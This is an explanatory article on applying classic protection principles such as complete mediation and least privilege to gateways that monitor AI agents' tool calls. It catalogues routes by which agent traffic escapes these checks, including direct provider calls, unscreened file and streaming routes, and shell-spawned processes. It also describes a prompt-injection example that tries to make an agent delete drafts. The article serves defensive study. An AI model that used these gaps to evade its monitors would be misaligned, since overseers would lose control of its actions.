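# Classic computer protection principles applied to the external oversight of AI agents

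## What are the protection principles, and what is an agent gateway?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it act, for instance by reading files, querying a database or sending email. Each action begins as a tool call, a structured request in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments. Companies that deploy agents increasingly put a service called an agent gateway between the agent and the models, tools or networks it uses. The gateway inspects the traffic and blocks requests that break a rule. Because it runs outside the model, its checks don't depend on how well training has shaped the model's behaviour.

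Operating systems have had to control programs from outside since several people first shared one computer, long before language models existed. In the 1970s, engineers wrote down principles for making this control dependable. Four of them apply directly to agent gateways: complete mediation (check every access), least privilege (grant only the authority the job needs), fail-safe defaults (refuse access unless a rule permits it) and economy of mechanism (keep the checking machinery small and simple).

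### Eight principles for shared computers

All four principles appear in a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which deals with computers that serve many people at once when those people should not all have the same authority. In one example, an airline reservations clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while a gate clerk may also print the full passenger list. The airline might keep that list from the reservations desk so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The computer has to prevent three kinds of violation: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and stopping other people from using it. The biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system.

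Security of this sort is a negative requirement. Its designers must show that no unauthorised act can happen, which means anticipating every threat, and in 1975 nobody could do that for a large system. Penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

- Economy of mechanism: make the design as small and simple as it can be.
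- Fail-safe defaults: start from no access, and let the rules state when to grant it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object against the authority of the requester.
- Open design: depend on secret keys, never on a secret design.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys that different people or programs hold.
- Least privilege: let each program and each user work with the least authority that will do the job.
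- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery between users as possible, because information can leak through what they share.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit.

They added two ideas from physical security that apply less well to computers: comparing the work a break-in requires with the attacker's resources, and reliably recording break-ins. They described the principles as warnings. If a design violates one, it needs a careful review to establish that the problem is either accounted for or unimportant. A gateway that violates a principle is therefore not necessarily insecure, but someone should explain why the violation is acceptable.

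*Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the list to five principles that Saltzer published in 1974, based on experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Research on agents has returned to complete mediation. Kim et al. (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, include it with least privilege among the three principles that should guide the defence of agents, because an agent combines a language model with ordinary software and inherits that software's long-standing problems. They mention fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism only in passing, as further principles that could apply.

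### The four principles in an operating system

Complete mediation is easiest to see in the memory hardware of a shared computer. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a descriptor register, which holds two numbers for the running program. The base marks where the program's share of memory starts, and the bound sets how far past that point it extends. With a base of 5,000 and a bound of 1,000, the program can touch only addresses 5,000 to 6,000. Extra hardware on the path to memory checks every reference against those limits, and no instruction can reach memory by another route.

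The principle also requires these checks while the system starts up, recovers from a crash, shuts down or undergoes maintenance. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The principle also calls for scepticism about proposals to save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because a stored result goes out of date as soon as someone's authority changes.

The same machine illustrates least privilege. If any program could load new numbers into the descriptor register, the limits would protect nothing. The processor therefore keeps a privileged state bit, which must be on for a program to load the register. Only the supervisor, the program that shares out the machine, runs with the bit on. An error in an ordinary program can then do damage only within that program's own area. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives a present-day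 example, Android, whose file-system sandbox keeps each app out of other apps' files. The paper observes that agents typically lack a comparable restriction, because an agent has access to all of its tools whether or not the current task calls for them.

A familiar example of fail-safe defaults is the access control list, which names the people who may open a file and denies access to everyone else. This is preferable to listing the people to keep out, because omissions are easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a colleague off the list of permitted users, the colleague soon complains and the administrator corrects it. If the administrator leaves an intruder off a list of forbidden users, the system keeps working for everybody and the error can remain for years. When a check itself stops working, it is said to fail closed if requests then stop, and to fail open if they go through.

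Economy of mechanism also makes it easier to find errors that ordinary use does not reveal. People normally do not try to get access they should not have, so they do not notice when the system would allow it. Someone has to find these errors by reading the software line by line, which is practical only for a small mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is again the supervisor. It protects itself from user programs with the same hardware that separates users from one another, so reviewers have only one mechanism to inspect.

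### The reference monitor and what it rests on

The checker itself had received a name and a specification three years earlier. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a study of how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reports the findings of a panel whose main worry was a malicious user with a valid account and the ability to write programs. (E. L. Glaser, who chaired the panel, is also the person whom Saltzer and Schroeder credit with suggesting fail-safe defaults, in 1965.)

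Anderson's answer is the reference monitor, a checker that stands between subjects and objects. Subjects are the users and programs that ask for access, and objects are what they ask to access, such as files, devices, memory or other programs. The access matrix is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists whether the subject may read, write or execute the object. The monitor checks every reference a subject makes to an object against this table.

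The idea has three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. The second requirement means that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program relied on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that hardware check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either. GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too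 many to analyze completely, and testers had already penetrated it in several exercises. Any gateway that lets some traffic past because other software is supposed to handle it has the same problem, since that software must then meet the requirements too.

Two of Anderson's requirements reappear in the 1975 list as complete mediation and economy of mechanism. Least privilege and fail-safe defaults apply more to the policy, the set of rules that the monitor enforces. Both the monitor and the policy must be sound, because even a flawless monitor will let harmful requests through if its policy is lax.

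Anderson's panel saw little chance of securing a finished system by adding protection afterwards, and a gateway is such an addition. But the panel thought a system that only answered queries could be acceptably secure on the machines of 1972 if its monitor checked every reference to the database and users could make queries but not write their own programs. The people who built and maintained the software would still need to be trustworthy, since any of them could hide a way around the controls. An agent with a few fixed tools resembles that query system, while an agent that can run arbitrary commands is closer to the general programming for which the panel recommended a new design from the ground up.

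Even a correct monitor is useless if an attacker can alter the operating system it runs on. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the parts whose failure would break the policy. "Trusted" here means that security relies on a part, whether or not the part deserves it. An early specification by MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, defined the term as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. For agents the set is wider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several American universities among others, includes the host operating system, the sandbox (the isolated environment that limits what the agent's programs can reach), the monitor and the policy itself. Most tools are outside the set, except for any component that enforcement depends on.

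### Where a check on an agent can sit

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes how an agent works in a loop. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model may reply with one or more tool calls, which the software runs before sending the results back. This repeats until the model has enough to complete the request. Because the model runs nothing itself, other software can always intervene between a tool call and its execution.

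The older vocabulary applies quite well to agents. In *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, the requests are system calls, the subjects are users and processes, and the objects are files and network sockets. With an agent, the requests are tool calls, the subject is the agent, and the objects are mailboxes, drives and company databases.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a finance agent that Google uses as an example to explain its own gateway. The agent has tools to search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Under the company's one policy for the agent, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com before the earnings release, however urgent the request or senior the requester.

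One place to put a check is between the agent's software and the model. A gateway there can read the user's request, the conversation so far and the proposed tool call before the agent's software receives that call. For the finance agent, it could compare an email's recipient with what the user asked for.

A gateway can also sit between the agent's software and its tools, often in front of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. There, it receives the call the agent sends, with its final arguments, and the result that comes back. It may not have access to the conversation that led to the call.

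Further out, a proxy can inspect egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. It can cover any program in the environment, including programs that no tool call mentions, as long as the network has no other exit. It will have trouble distinguishing quarterly results from last year's published accounts without more context than the traffic's destination and data.

Developers can also build guardrails (single checks on a request, a reply or a tool call) into the agent's own software, for example as a function that runs just before each tool. Such a check has the most information about what the agent is doing, but it is also the least separate from the agent, because anything that can alter the agent's software may be able to alter the check too. For a related reason, *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, requires a monitor outside the model's reasoning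 loop, which an attacker can manipulate through prompt injection (text in a document, web page or tool result that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions). It also limits its connections with agent software to three choke points, citing both economy of mechanism and complete mediation.

Choosing where to enforce a policy involves a trade-off. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a semantic gap between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which software can enforce it. An operating system can stop a browser from writing to a certain folder, but it cannot decide which cookies the browser should send to which website, because only the browser has the necessary information. Operating systems and browsers have had decades to settle which layer decides what. Agents turn a broad request in plain language directly into low-level actions, with few layers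 in between where a check could have the information it needs.

Companies therefore tend to combine positions. Google Cloud lists identity checks and role-based rules for incoming requests, scanners for prompts and replies, controls over which tool servers an agent may contact, and a policy engine that evaluates individual tool calls. Such a combination can still count as one reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to span egress proxies and tool gateways, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it runs and nothing can bypass them. This condition is hard to meet, and each added enforcement point also enlarges the trusted computing base, so wider coverage sacrifices some economy of mechanism.

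### One tool call, from proposal to verdict

Suppose a user asks the finance agent to email the unreleased results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail address. Google's Agent Gateway intercepts both model and tool traffic, and the call passes through four steps.

The gateway first has to identify which agent is making a request, so each request carries an identity token. This is the modern form of Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a unique identity for each agent and a central registry of the tools and destinations that the organisation has approved.

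The model then proposes a call to the email tool, with the investor's address and the Gmail address as recipients. The gateway intercepts the model's reply and holds it before it reaches the agent's software. It uses the agent's identity to look up the policies that apply, then passes the proposed call, the policies and the conversation to a separate policy engine.

The engine then evaluates the call against two standards. The call must match what the user asked for, and it must comply with the company's policies. Here the user did ask for the email, but the policy forbids it, so the call fails. (The judge in Google's engine is itself a language model, which raises questions of its own.)

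The last step is enforcement. The engine replaces the model's whole reply, including the tool call, with a denial message, so the email tool never runs. If the user had asked for an email to the company's controller, the call would have been allowed and the reply would have reached the agent unchanged.

Ordinary permissions could not have separated the two emails, because the agent is allowed to send email in both cases and only the recipients differ. In a third case from Google's example, the agent reads a planning document with hidden text that tells it to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The engine denies the deletion because the user did not request it and no policy allows deletions. The company had written no rule against deleting drafts, but the call fails without one, much as a user's request fails when their name is missing from an access control list. Google's *Driving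 Developer Excellence* also describes the gateway as a single point of enforcement that denies by default. This is a vendor's account of how its own product is meant to be set up.

The cycle also has a formal version. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, begin with a state *s*, which holds everything about the environment that matters to the policy. A run of the agent is a sequence of tool calls *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, each consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. Two functions do the work:

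Δ : *S* × *T* → *S*

Π : *S* → {Allow, Block}

The transition function Δ takes the current state and a proposed call and returns the state that would follow. The policy predicate Π takes a state and returns a verdict on it. When the agent proposes call *t*ₖ in state *s*ₖ, the monitor suspends execution and projects the next state:

*s*′ₖ₊₁ = Δ(*s*ₖ, *t*ₖ)

If Π(*s*′ₖ₊₁) = Block, the tool does not run. The monitor discards the projected state, so *s*ₖ₊₁ = *s*ₖ, and returns structured feedback that the agent can use to try to recover. If the verdict is Allow, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one.

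The finance agent's policy fits this form if the state records what the agent has read and what each recipient has received. The state starts empty. The agent proposes to read the results file, Δ projects a state in which the agent holds unreleased figures, and Π allows the read. The agent then proposes to email the figures to the outside investor. Δ projects a state in which an outside address has received them, and Π returns Block. Π would have allowed an email to the same investor about a meeting room.

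Because the state records earlier steps, the monitor can refuse a step that would be harmless in isolation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, regards this need to consider history as one of the main differences between agents and the systems of 1975. Many existing policy engines decide each request without considering earlier ones in the session. But an agent can cause harm through a sequence of individually permitted actions, and authority often passes from a person to a planning agent to a second agent that carries out the work. In Tallam's view, the old principles need no revision but do need new mechanisms to enforce them. Complete mediation, for example, expands from checking every access to checking every step of the agent's loop.

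The formal version depends on an accurate Δ and a monitor that attackers cannot bypass or tamper with, but it guarantees neither. The monitor evaluates the state that Δ predicts, so if Δ leaves out some of a call's effects, the monitor evaluates a state that will never exist. Predicting what an email will do is fairly simple, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do is much harder. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume an attacker who can influence the agent's instructions and data, and who knows the tools and the policy, but who cannot bypass or disable the monitor or modify the policy. This assumption treats Anderson's first two requirements as already met, and people have to examine a working gateway to find out whether it meets them.

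### The model as an untrusted component

The model does not appear in Δ or Π. It proposes calls, and the verdict does not depend on why it proposed them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. An operating system similarly runs a process without assuming it is trustworthy, and has to cope with any system call a hostile process might make.

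Calling the model "untrusted" means that the security argument should hold whether or not the model has bad aims, has learned to game its tests, or contains a hidden backdoor. It should also hold when an honest model makes a mistake or is misled by a prompt injection. The argument therefore concerns the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which an agent touches protected resources, such as file access, command execution and network connections. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it runs, no violation has occurred, regardless of why the model attempted it. The model may also attack the monitor itself, so every part of the trusted computing base that the model can reach must withstand hostile use.

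The position paper supports this with an analysis of eleven published attacks on commercial agents. It finds that information flowed where it should not have in all eleven, that at least six violated least privilege, and that three violated complete mediation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same researchers chose the attacks and decided afterwards which principles each one violated. The analysis also cannot show how much useful work the agents would have lost under stricter rules.

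The paper argues against relying only on making the model itself robust, for two reasons. A model that decides what it is authorised to do has to interpret natural-language instructions, which are ambiguous, and its behaviour can vary from one run to the next or change when an attacker alters the input. Attackers have repeatedly got past model-based defences, first in image recognition and then in language models. Narrowing what an explicit policy permits also keeps every earlier prohibition in place, as long as enforcement is correct, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. The paper grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

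The position's weakest point is the policy. An Android developer knows roughly what an app is for and can request a fixed set of permissions, but an agent gets its task from a user in a sentence or two, and the task can change along the way. Even if a monitor enforces the policy perfectly, the policy may not express what the user or the company wanted. The paper treats translating their intent into a policy as an open research problem.

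Another objection is that outside controls are necessary but unlikely to last, because a capable enough agent will find the weak spot in whatever confines it. Incidents in 2026 lend this worry some support. The paper attributes those failures to incomplete implementation of the principles and argues that they do not show containment is impossible. It also acknowledges that such containment is difficult to build and validate, particularly where it depends on large, general-purpose services.

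## Which requests never reach the gateway?

A monitor can check only the calls that reach it, so complete mediation depends first on which traffic goes through the gateway. The descriptor register of 1975 sat on the only path to memory, but a gateway is a network address that programs use only because someone configured them to.

### Direct calls to the model provider

A model provider answers any request that carries a valid credential, often an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Suppose the company with the finance agent installs a gateway, but a nightly job an engineer wrote a year earlier still holds its own key and calls the provider directly to summarise the ledgers. The job keeps working, so nobody notices. The gateway never receives the model's replies, so it can't apply the rule about unreleased results to them, and its log has no record of the job. If the job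 also carries out actions that the model proposes, only the job's own code can stop a bad one, unless the tools are behind their own gateway.

Shared keys make such jobs harder to find. Microsoft warns in its guidance on gateways for the Azure OpenAI service that applications that cannot use the company's identity system must share a single key with full access. The provider then cannot tell them apart. Agents add to the problem because they tend to run with somebody else's credentials. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits access to whatever its user can reach, often including the network, the file system and the credentials in memory. A key that an engineer keeps for experiments may therefore be available to every agent that engineer starts.

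Some companies first notice that requests bypass the approved route when they track costs. AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock Usage Through Tagged Application Inference Profiles Using SCPs* deals with charging each team for its use of Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Developers could still call models directly, and the cost tracking missed those calls, as a safety check on the approved route would have.

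### Keys, identity rules and network blocks

One way to prevent applications from bypassing the gateway is to give provider credentials only to the gateway, so that an application's direct calls to the provider fail. Microsoft recommends this for Azure OpenAI. The application proves its identity to the gateway, which then uses its own identity with the model service. If the gateway forwards each application's own credential, the application could also use that credential to call the provider directly, and Microsoft tells operators to prevent this.

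The same reasoning applies inside the agent's environment. Red Hat says a production platform must supply credentials to a sandbox without exposing them to the agent's execution context, the place most vulnerable to prompt injection. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, goes further by tying each credential to a second key held by the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls. A stolen credential is then useless on its own, and the model never receives the credential or the second key.

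Custody of keys works only for keys the company knows about. It does not cover a key issued before the gateway existed, an employee's personal account, or a new key that a developer has permission to create. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* partly addresses the last case with a rule that restricts creating and using separate Bedrock API keys, which give access to the service outside its standard role-based controls. (An SCP, or service control policy, limits what the accounts in an organisation can do, whatever their own administrators allow.) Custody also makes the gateway a more valuable target, because one service now holds everyone's credentials.

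Identity rules instead have the provider refuse direct calls. The sample rule in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* denies three actions on a chosen model: an ordinary call, a streamed call and the creation of a batch job. Covering batch jobs matters because forgotten direct calls are likely to be in background work. But the rule lists what to refuse, and Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to list what to permit. If the provider adds another way to call the model, the rule won't block it until someone extends the list. Another AWS sample refuses every Bedrock action on any model outside an approved set. That is closer to the 1975 advice, but it still lets people call approved models directly. To enforce a single route, an operator has to refuse model calls from every identity except the gateway's.

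These rules apply to only one provider, so an AWS rule has no effect on a key for another company's models. Even within AWS, a rule may cover only one access route. Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have* describes a condition that blocks all calls made through AWS-managed tool servers, but acknowledges that agents with direct command-line access can bypass it. The article also describes a useful alternative, in which the provider applies the check. An organisation can have AWS apply a chosen set of guardrails to every model call from the accounts it covers, including direct calls that do not specify a guardrail. Direct calls then get some screening, but still bypass any policies that exist only in the company's own gateway.

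The remaining remedy is to block all other egress, so that programs in the agent's environment can reach a provider only through the gateway. Silverlock recommends this in addition to checks on tool calls, because those checks achieve little if the agent can open its own connection to the internet. A network control again lacks context, so it can distinguish one customer account or operation from another only if the protocol reveals that information or a trusted point decrypts the traffic. It can therefore easily block an unapproved provider, but separating approved from unapproved uses of the same provider is considerably harder.

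Google combines a network route with a deployment rule. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway by default blocks tool servers and agents that are missing from the company's registry. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* describes an organisation-wide constraint that lets developers deploy an agent only if they bind it to an approved gateway. The constraint applies when someone creates or updates an agent, so on its own it won't move an agent that is already running onto the gateway. The gateway governs agents on only two Google platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise, so a company's agents on laptops or in another cloud need separate arrangements.

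A company that wants complete mediation probably needs all three remedies, because they fail in different cases. A forgotten key does no harm on a machine whose network cannot reach the provider, and an identity rule can block a company account even on a machine outside that network. None of the remedies covers an employee who uses a personal account on a personal device.

### Routes that the gateway forwards unread

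Traffic can reach a gateway and still pass through unchecked. API7 states in *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for its AISIX gateway, that AISIX runs no guardrail on its Files routes, which programs use to upload, list, download and delete documents at a provider. A rule that would block a sentence in a chat message is therefore not applied to the same sentence in an uploaded file. API7 advises customers to screen such content before it reaches the gateway.

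The gap is easy to miss. The usage entry for a file transfer has empty guardrail fields and no marker showing that no check took place. An operator who attaches a strict guardrail to the whole environment gets no warning that it doesn't cover these routes.

Naming causes another gap. AISIX lets operators group several models and send requests to the group, and it chooses guardrails by the name the caller used. A guardrail attached to one model therefore runs when a program requests that model by name, but not when a program requests the group and AISIX picks the same model. Complete mediation covers access to an object under any name, so the operator has to attach the guardrail again for each group.

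Google's policy engine also depends on configuration. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells the operator to write a condition listing the request paths that the gateway should send to the engine. The engine doesn't check model calls on unlisted paths, although the gateway's other controls still apply. When a company adopts a new model provider, someone has to remember to add its paths to the condition.

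Streamed replies are another exception. Many applications have the model send its answer in pieces as it generates them, so users don't have to wait for the whole text. A check on a tool call needs the complete arguments, which may be spread over many pieces. Google's engine does not support streamed model replies. A streamed call produces either an error or no verdict, and Google Cloud tells developers to configure their agents without streaming. Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer describing the same limitation in November 2026, when the feature was still in preview.

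A gateway can check streamed replies by delaying them. When an enforcing guardrail covers replies, AISIX holds back the stream, in full or in sections, until the check has run. Coverage is still incomplete. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that some well-formed pieces of a kind AISIX does not recognise go through unread, because rejecting them would cut off correct replies. AISIX also does not scan the reasoning that a model generates before its answer. Earlier versions scanned that reasoning incidentally on some routes, so customers using those routes lost some coverage when they upgraded, even if they changed nothing else.

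### Covering text and covering tool calls

When a vendor says a gateway covers an agent's traffic, the vendor may mean a text guardrail or a tool-call check. A text guardrail searches messages for content such as a project codename, a card number or the typical wording of a prompt injection. A tool-call check evaluates an action based on which tool the agent is calling, with which arguments and on whose behalf.

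The finance agent needs checks on both text and tool calls. If it emails the quarterly figures to an outside investor in ordinary words, a keyword filter may find nothing wrong, but a tool-call check can block the email because of its recipient. If it instead quotes the figures in a chat reply to a colleague who should not see them, it makes no tool call for Google's engine to evaluate, and only a check on text could catch the leak.

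Operators can easily believe they are inspecting both model traffic and tool calls when they are inspecting only one. In AISIX, a guardrail attached to a model does not inspect calls to MCP tools, and one attached to an MCP server does not inspect model traffic, because no single request involves both. *Guardrail Behavior* tells operators to attach the guardrail to the whole environment or to add one attachment of each kind. Even then, AISIX searches the arguments of a tool call as text, which is different from deciding whether the action is allowed.

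According to the Google Cloud overview, Google's gateway accepts all web traffic but extracts details such as a tool's name only from MCP traffic. A rule that limits an agent to read-only tools can therefore work for a tool behind an MCP server but not for the same service behind an ordinary web interface. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* states that the gateway's integration with Model Armor, Google's text screening service, does not screen documents such as PDFs. For messages between users and agents, the integration covers only agents built with Google's own development kit.

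These gaps matter less where the two kinds of check overlap. Google gives the example of a planning document with hidden instructions to delete drafts. A text screen that skips documents would miss the instructions, but the tool-call check would still block the deletion.

### Mediation as an assumption

Research papers tend to state explicitly that someone else must secure the route. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) criticise defences that work at the level of declared tools for relying on this. Such a defence covers only the actions that go through the tool interface, which excludes a script that the agent writes and runs. Complete mediation, which should be a property of a reference monitor, therefore becomes an assumption about the deployment.

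KAIROS runs the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and moves the monitor to the machine's edge. Tool calls and scripts then reach the monitor in the same form, since both have to cross the edge as file or network operations. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes prompt injections, this design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

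That result measures how well KAIROS decides about actions that reach it. The claim that all actions reach it rests on three assumptions, which Hempel and colleagues state: the monitored channels are the only ones out of the virtual machine, the host and the monitor are trustworthy and correct, and the connection to the model provider counts as internal to the agent because the provider does not collude with an attacker. The design exempts the provider connection, which many commercial gateways are built to monitor. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the need for the exemption, but companies generally can't do that with the leading closed models.

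*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) offers much stronger evidence about the check itself. It presents a policy language with a core decision procedure backed by proofs that the proof checker Lean has verified. However, the proofs cover only what happens after a call arrives. The paper assumes that all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a point that the policy describes, and that nobody can modify the path from the monitor to the tools. Its prototype enforces the boundary inside an ordinary Python process, which, as the paper acknowledges, does not isolate arbitrary Python code. A company could install a verified monitor of this kind and still have a nightly job that bypasses it by calling the provider directly.

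These assumptions should not count against the research, because no monitor can prove facts about a network it does not control, and an operator can check a stated assumption. Silverlock also states plainly that the guarantees of the Cloudflare design hold only if neither programs nor traffic can bypass the points of enforcement.

### How an operator can test the route

The easiest test is to check the platform's actual configuration. Google Cloud has a query that returns the gateway bound to an agent, and an empty result means the binding failed. For a single request, an operator can check the gateway's log to see whether the policy engine was involved.

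Configuration shows what should happen, so the next step is to attempt a direct call with an ordinary account and confirm that the provider refuses it. Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* shows what such a refusal looks like. While troubleshooting errors, the consultancy found that an organisation-wide rule explicitly denied its requests on both the US and the global route to the model. An operator testing for mediation needs to see a refusal on every route the provider offers, since a refusal on one is no evidence about the others.

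A similar test works for routes inside the gateway. The operator writes a rule that blocks a harmless made-up phrase, then sends the phrase through each kind of request the company uses: chat, file upload, tool call, streamed and unstreamed. Any route that lets the phrase through is unscreened, regardless of what the log shows. API7's change to the scanning of reasoning is a good reason to repeat the test after each upgrade.

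Audit modes are of limited help in finding requests that bypass the gateway. Google's gateway can evaluate traffic without blocking it and, as Google Cloud describes, report what it would have blocked. The report helps identify rules that are too strict, but it covers only traffic that the gateway intercepted. To find calls that went elsewhere, an operator needs the provider's records. If the provider's usage data for the company's accounts include more calls than the gateway's log, the extra calls took another route. This comparison would expose the nightly job, but not calls made through a personal account, because the company never receives that account's usage data.

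Passing all these tests doesn't prove complete mediation, because the tests can find an open route but can't show that no others exist. Complete mediation is a negative requirement of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder described.

### Remembered checks

A request can also pass through the gateway and receive an answer that is out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and required the system to update remembered results whenever authority changes. They also saw that it is awkward to revoke access while someone is using it. If an owner withdraws permission from someone who has the file open, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off at once may ruin their work.

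A provider key is a remembered check, because the provider verifies that the key is valid but cannot tell whether the company still approves the job using it. Silverlock notes that credentials designed for long-lived software outlast an agent's task and remain in memory and logs. It proposes that each credential expire when the task ends.

Policy changes also take time to apply. According to Google Cloud, its constraint on approved gateways takes up to 15 minutes to take effect, and turning the policy engine's comparison of calls with the user's request on or off can take a few minutes. If an administrator tightens a rule during an incident, the old rule may still apply for a while.

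Agents usually resend the whole conversation with every request. If the gateway checks all of it each time, one old message that matches a rule blocks the rest of the session. To avoid this, AISIX has an optional setting, described in *Guardrail Behavior*, that checks only the latest turn. The older messages still go to the model, but a rule that an administrator adds mid-session is never applied to them.

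Silverlock proposes a stricter procedure for an agent that is about to receive sensitive data. The harness holds the data back while every enforcement point switches to narrower permissions, clears its cached decisions and confirms the change. The network also closes open connections or reauthorises them. The harness releases the data only after these steps are complete and every confirmation has arrived. This is a reference design without published measurements, and according to Silverlock, a broad version would probably refuse some harmless work. Cached answers need the same caution. If an agent summarises revenue data that Alice may see and reuses the summary for Bob, who may not see that data, it has in effect reused Alice's authority.

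Human approvals go out of date in the same way. Agenra ties each approval to the exact stored value the reviewer approved and lets the agent use that approval only once. In Shivakumar and colleagues' design, the monitor rejects the send if the agent edits a summary after approval. It also rejects a summary that the agent has recomputed with identical wording, so the reviewer has to approve the same text again.

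## Do the checks cover the commands and processes an agent starts?

A gateway that receives every tool call can still miss much of what a call starts. Suppose the company gives its finance agent a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes as text. The gateway receives each command as one tool call and allows or refuses it. An allowed command may start a script, which may start other programs. These programs can open files and network connections without another tool call, so they could send the unreleased results outside the company without the agent ever using its email tool.

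Coding agents routinely start commands and processes. They run on a developer's computer, where they edit source files, install packages and run tests, often through a shell. Three widely used ones are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI (CLI stands for command-line interface).

### Checks on a tool and checks on a process

Suppose a coding agent may write only inside its workspace, the folder that holds the current project. A developer can enforce this with a few lines of code in the file tool that refuse any path outside the workspace. But this check runs only when the agent uses that tool. A shell command can write to a file outside the workspace without triggering the check, so mediation is incomplete.

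The alternative is to check the running program, called a process. Every process has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. If the kernel holds limits for a process, it applies them to each request, as the descriptor register of 1975 did for memory references. Any processes started from that process inherit its limits. A kernel check also doesn't need the transition function Δ to predict what a program will do, because the kernel can allow or refuse each operation when the program attempts it.

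Sandboxes have the same weakness if they enclose only individual tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that such a sandbox gives incomplete protection if the tool inside it can reach an unrestricted shell, a helper program outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel. One of its examples is the agent IronClaw, which confines tools it calls directly but not those it calls through an MCP server. Another agent, NemoClaw, starts entirely inside a sandbox, which the paper says mitigates most of these concerns.

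### Mapping and testing three coding agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Ring-0 by Default*. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where the kernel runs. The title refers to their claim that any model output runs by default with the full authority of the person who started the agent.

They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, covering 19 areas such as files, processes and networking. They then looked for a counterpart to each one in coding agents, using product documentation, source code and published research. Starting from the textbooks let them notice mechanisms that agents lack altogether. Of the 116 mechanisms, 11 had carried over with essentially the same meaning and 65 were missing. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check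 that another route bypasses. The remaining 14 exist in agents but behave differently.

The 65 items judged missing are not a count of vulnerabilities. "Missing" means that the researchers found no counterpart, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on their own analysis of documentation and design. Most of the 65 are protections, such as resource limits and tamper-proof logs, but they also include a debugger and crash reports.

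Thirteen experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms on the three coding agents. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues chose mechanisms they could test safely and prioritized those they could not assess from documentation, so the 25 are not a random sample of the 116.

Each run took place in a fresh container with no route to the internet. The agents ran "headless", meaning they received the task on the command line and nobody interacted with them. In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model. These runs show whether the surrounding software blocks an action regardless of what a model would choose. In real-model runs, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions for all three agents.

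The researchers also varied the permission mode between default, edits (which lets the agent edit files with fewer prompts) and bypass (in which the user has switched approvals off). They judged results by inspecting the files and processes in the container, and counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

### File writes, network access and settings

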